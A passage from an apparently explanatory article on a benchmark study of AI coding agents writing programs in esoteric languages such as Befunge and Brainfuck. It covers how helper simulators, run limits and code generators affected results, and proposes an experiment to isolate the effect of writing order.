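| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone changed little. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini did much better in Brainfuck with the helper code, so they could use a generator but had trouble building a reliable one. In Befunge, Sonnet overtook Opus, which had solved 64 problems without help.

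The Befunge results are particularly informative because the helper code for that language contained no layout tools, only a Python simulator that runs Befunge programs. The agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter, so it isn't obvious why a second one helped so much. Perhaps they built the simulator into their own scripts to run many tests at once, changed it to show the pointer's path, or read its code to learn exactly what each instruction does. In any of these cases, GPT-5.4 mini's main difficulty would have been working out what its programs did rather than getting characters into the right cells.

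Sharma and colleagues also limited the number of times an agent could run its program on each problem to 3, 5, 15 or 30. Opus solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose, and Sonnet did so in Befunge. Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. It solved only four Befunge problems even with unlimited runs and the ability to rewrite any character repeatedly, so its poor results can't have come from being unable to change what it had already written.

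Opus didn't always need more runs either. When it had up to 30 runs per Brainfuck problem, the largest share of the problems it solved took three or fewer. It solved all of the first 20 Befunge problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to Opus finding a reusable method earlier, so that later problems took fewer tokens.

### Removed or bypassed?

GPT-5.4 xhigh writes from left to right, and as a coding agent it solved every Befunge problem, often by writing a Python program that produced the grid. This could mean that the constraint disappears once a model has a workspace, but the agent arguably avoided the task in question in those cases.

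The agents did use generators, as the objection says, but that isn't a sign that writing order was hurting them. The same agents used generators for Brainfuck, which has no second dimension, and for Whitespace, where the characters are invisible. Generators are useful for languages that are tedious to write by hand, whatever order the author writes in, and a human programmer who needed a long Brainfuck program might well use one too.

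A scratchpad is less of a bypass, because a reasoning model that works out a layout and then writes the grid row by row has done the task directly, in the usual order. However, models that could reason first still didn't do well at Befunge in EsoLang-Bench, although they may have failed for reasons unrelated to layout.

How much the constraint matters in practice depends on the setting. A coding agent can build a library once and reuse it in many programs. But completing a line of code in an editor within a fraction of a second leaves no time for a long scratchpad, and a chatbot without tools can't run a generator. In the last two settings, a model may have to write the early tokens before it has worked out the later ones.

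Researchers could vary only the editing tool to measure how much of the agents' success comes from escaping row order. They could give two copies of the same agent the same interpreter and scratchpad, but no way to run generators. One copy could only add characters to the end of a Befunge program, and would have to start a new file if it made a mistake. The other could place or change a character at any row and column, at any time. If the second copy solved many more problems, the ability to place and revise characters freely would be responsible. If both did equally well, the benefit of generators would have to come from something else, such as writing in a more familiar language or getting help with tracking the program's state.
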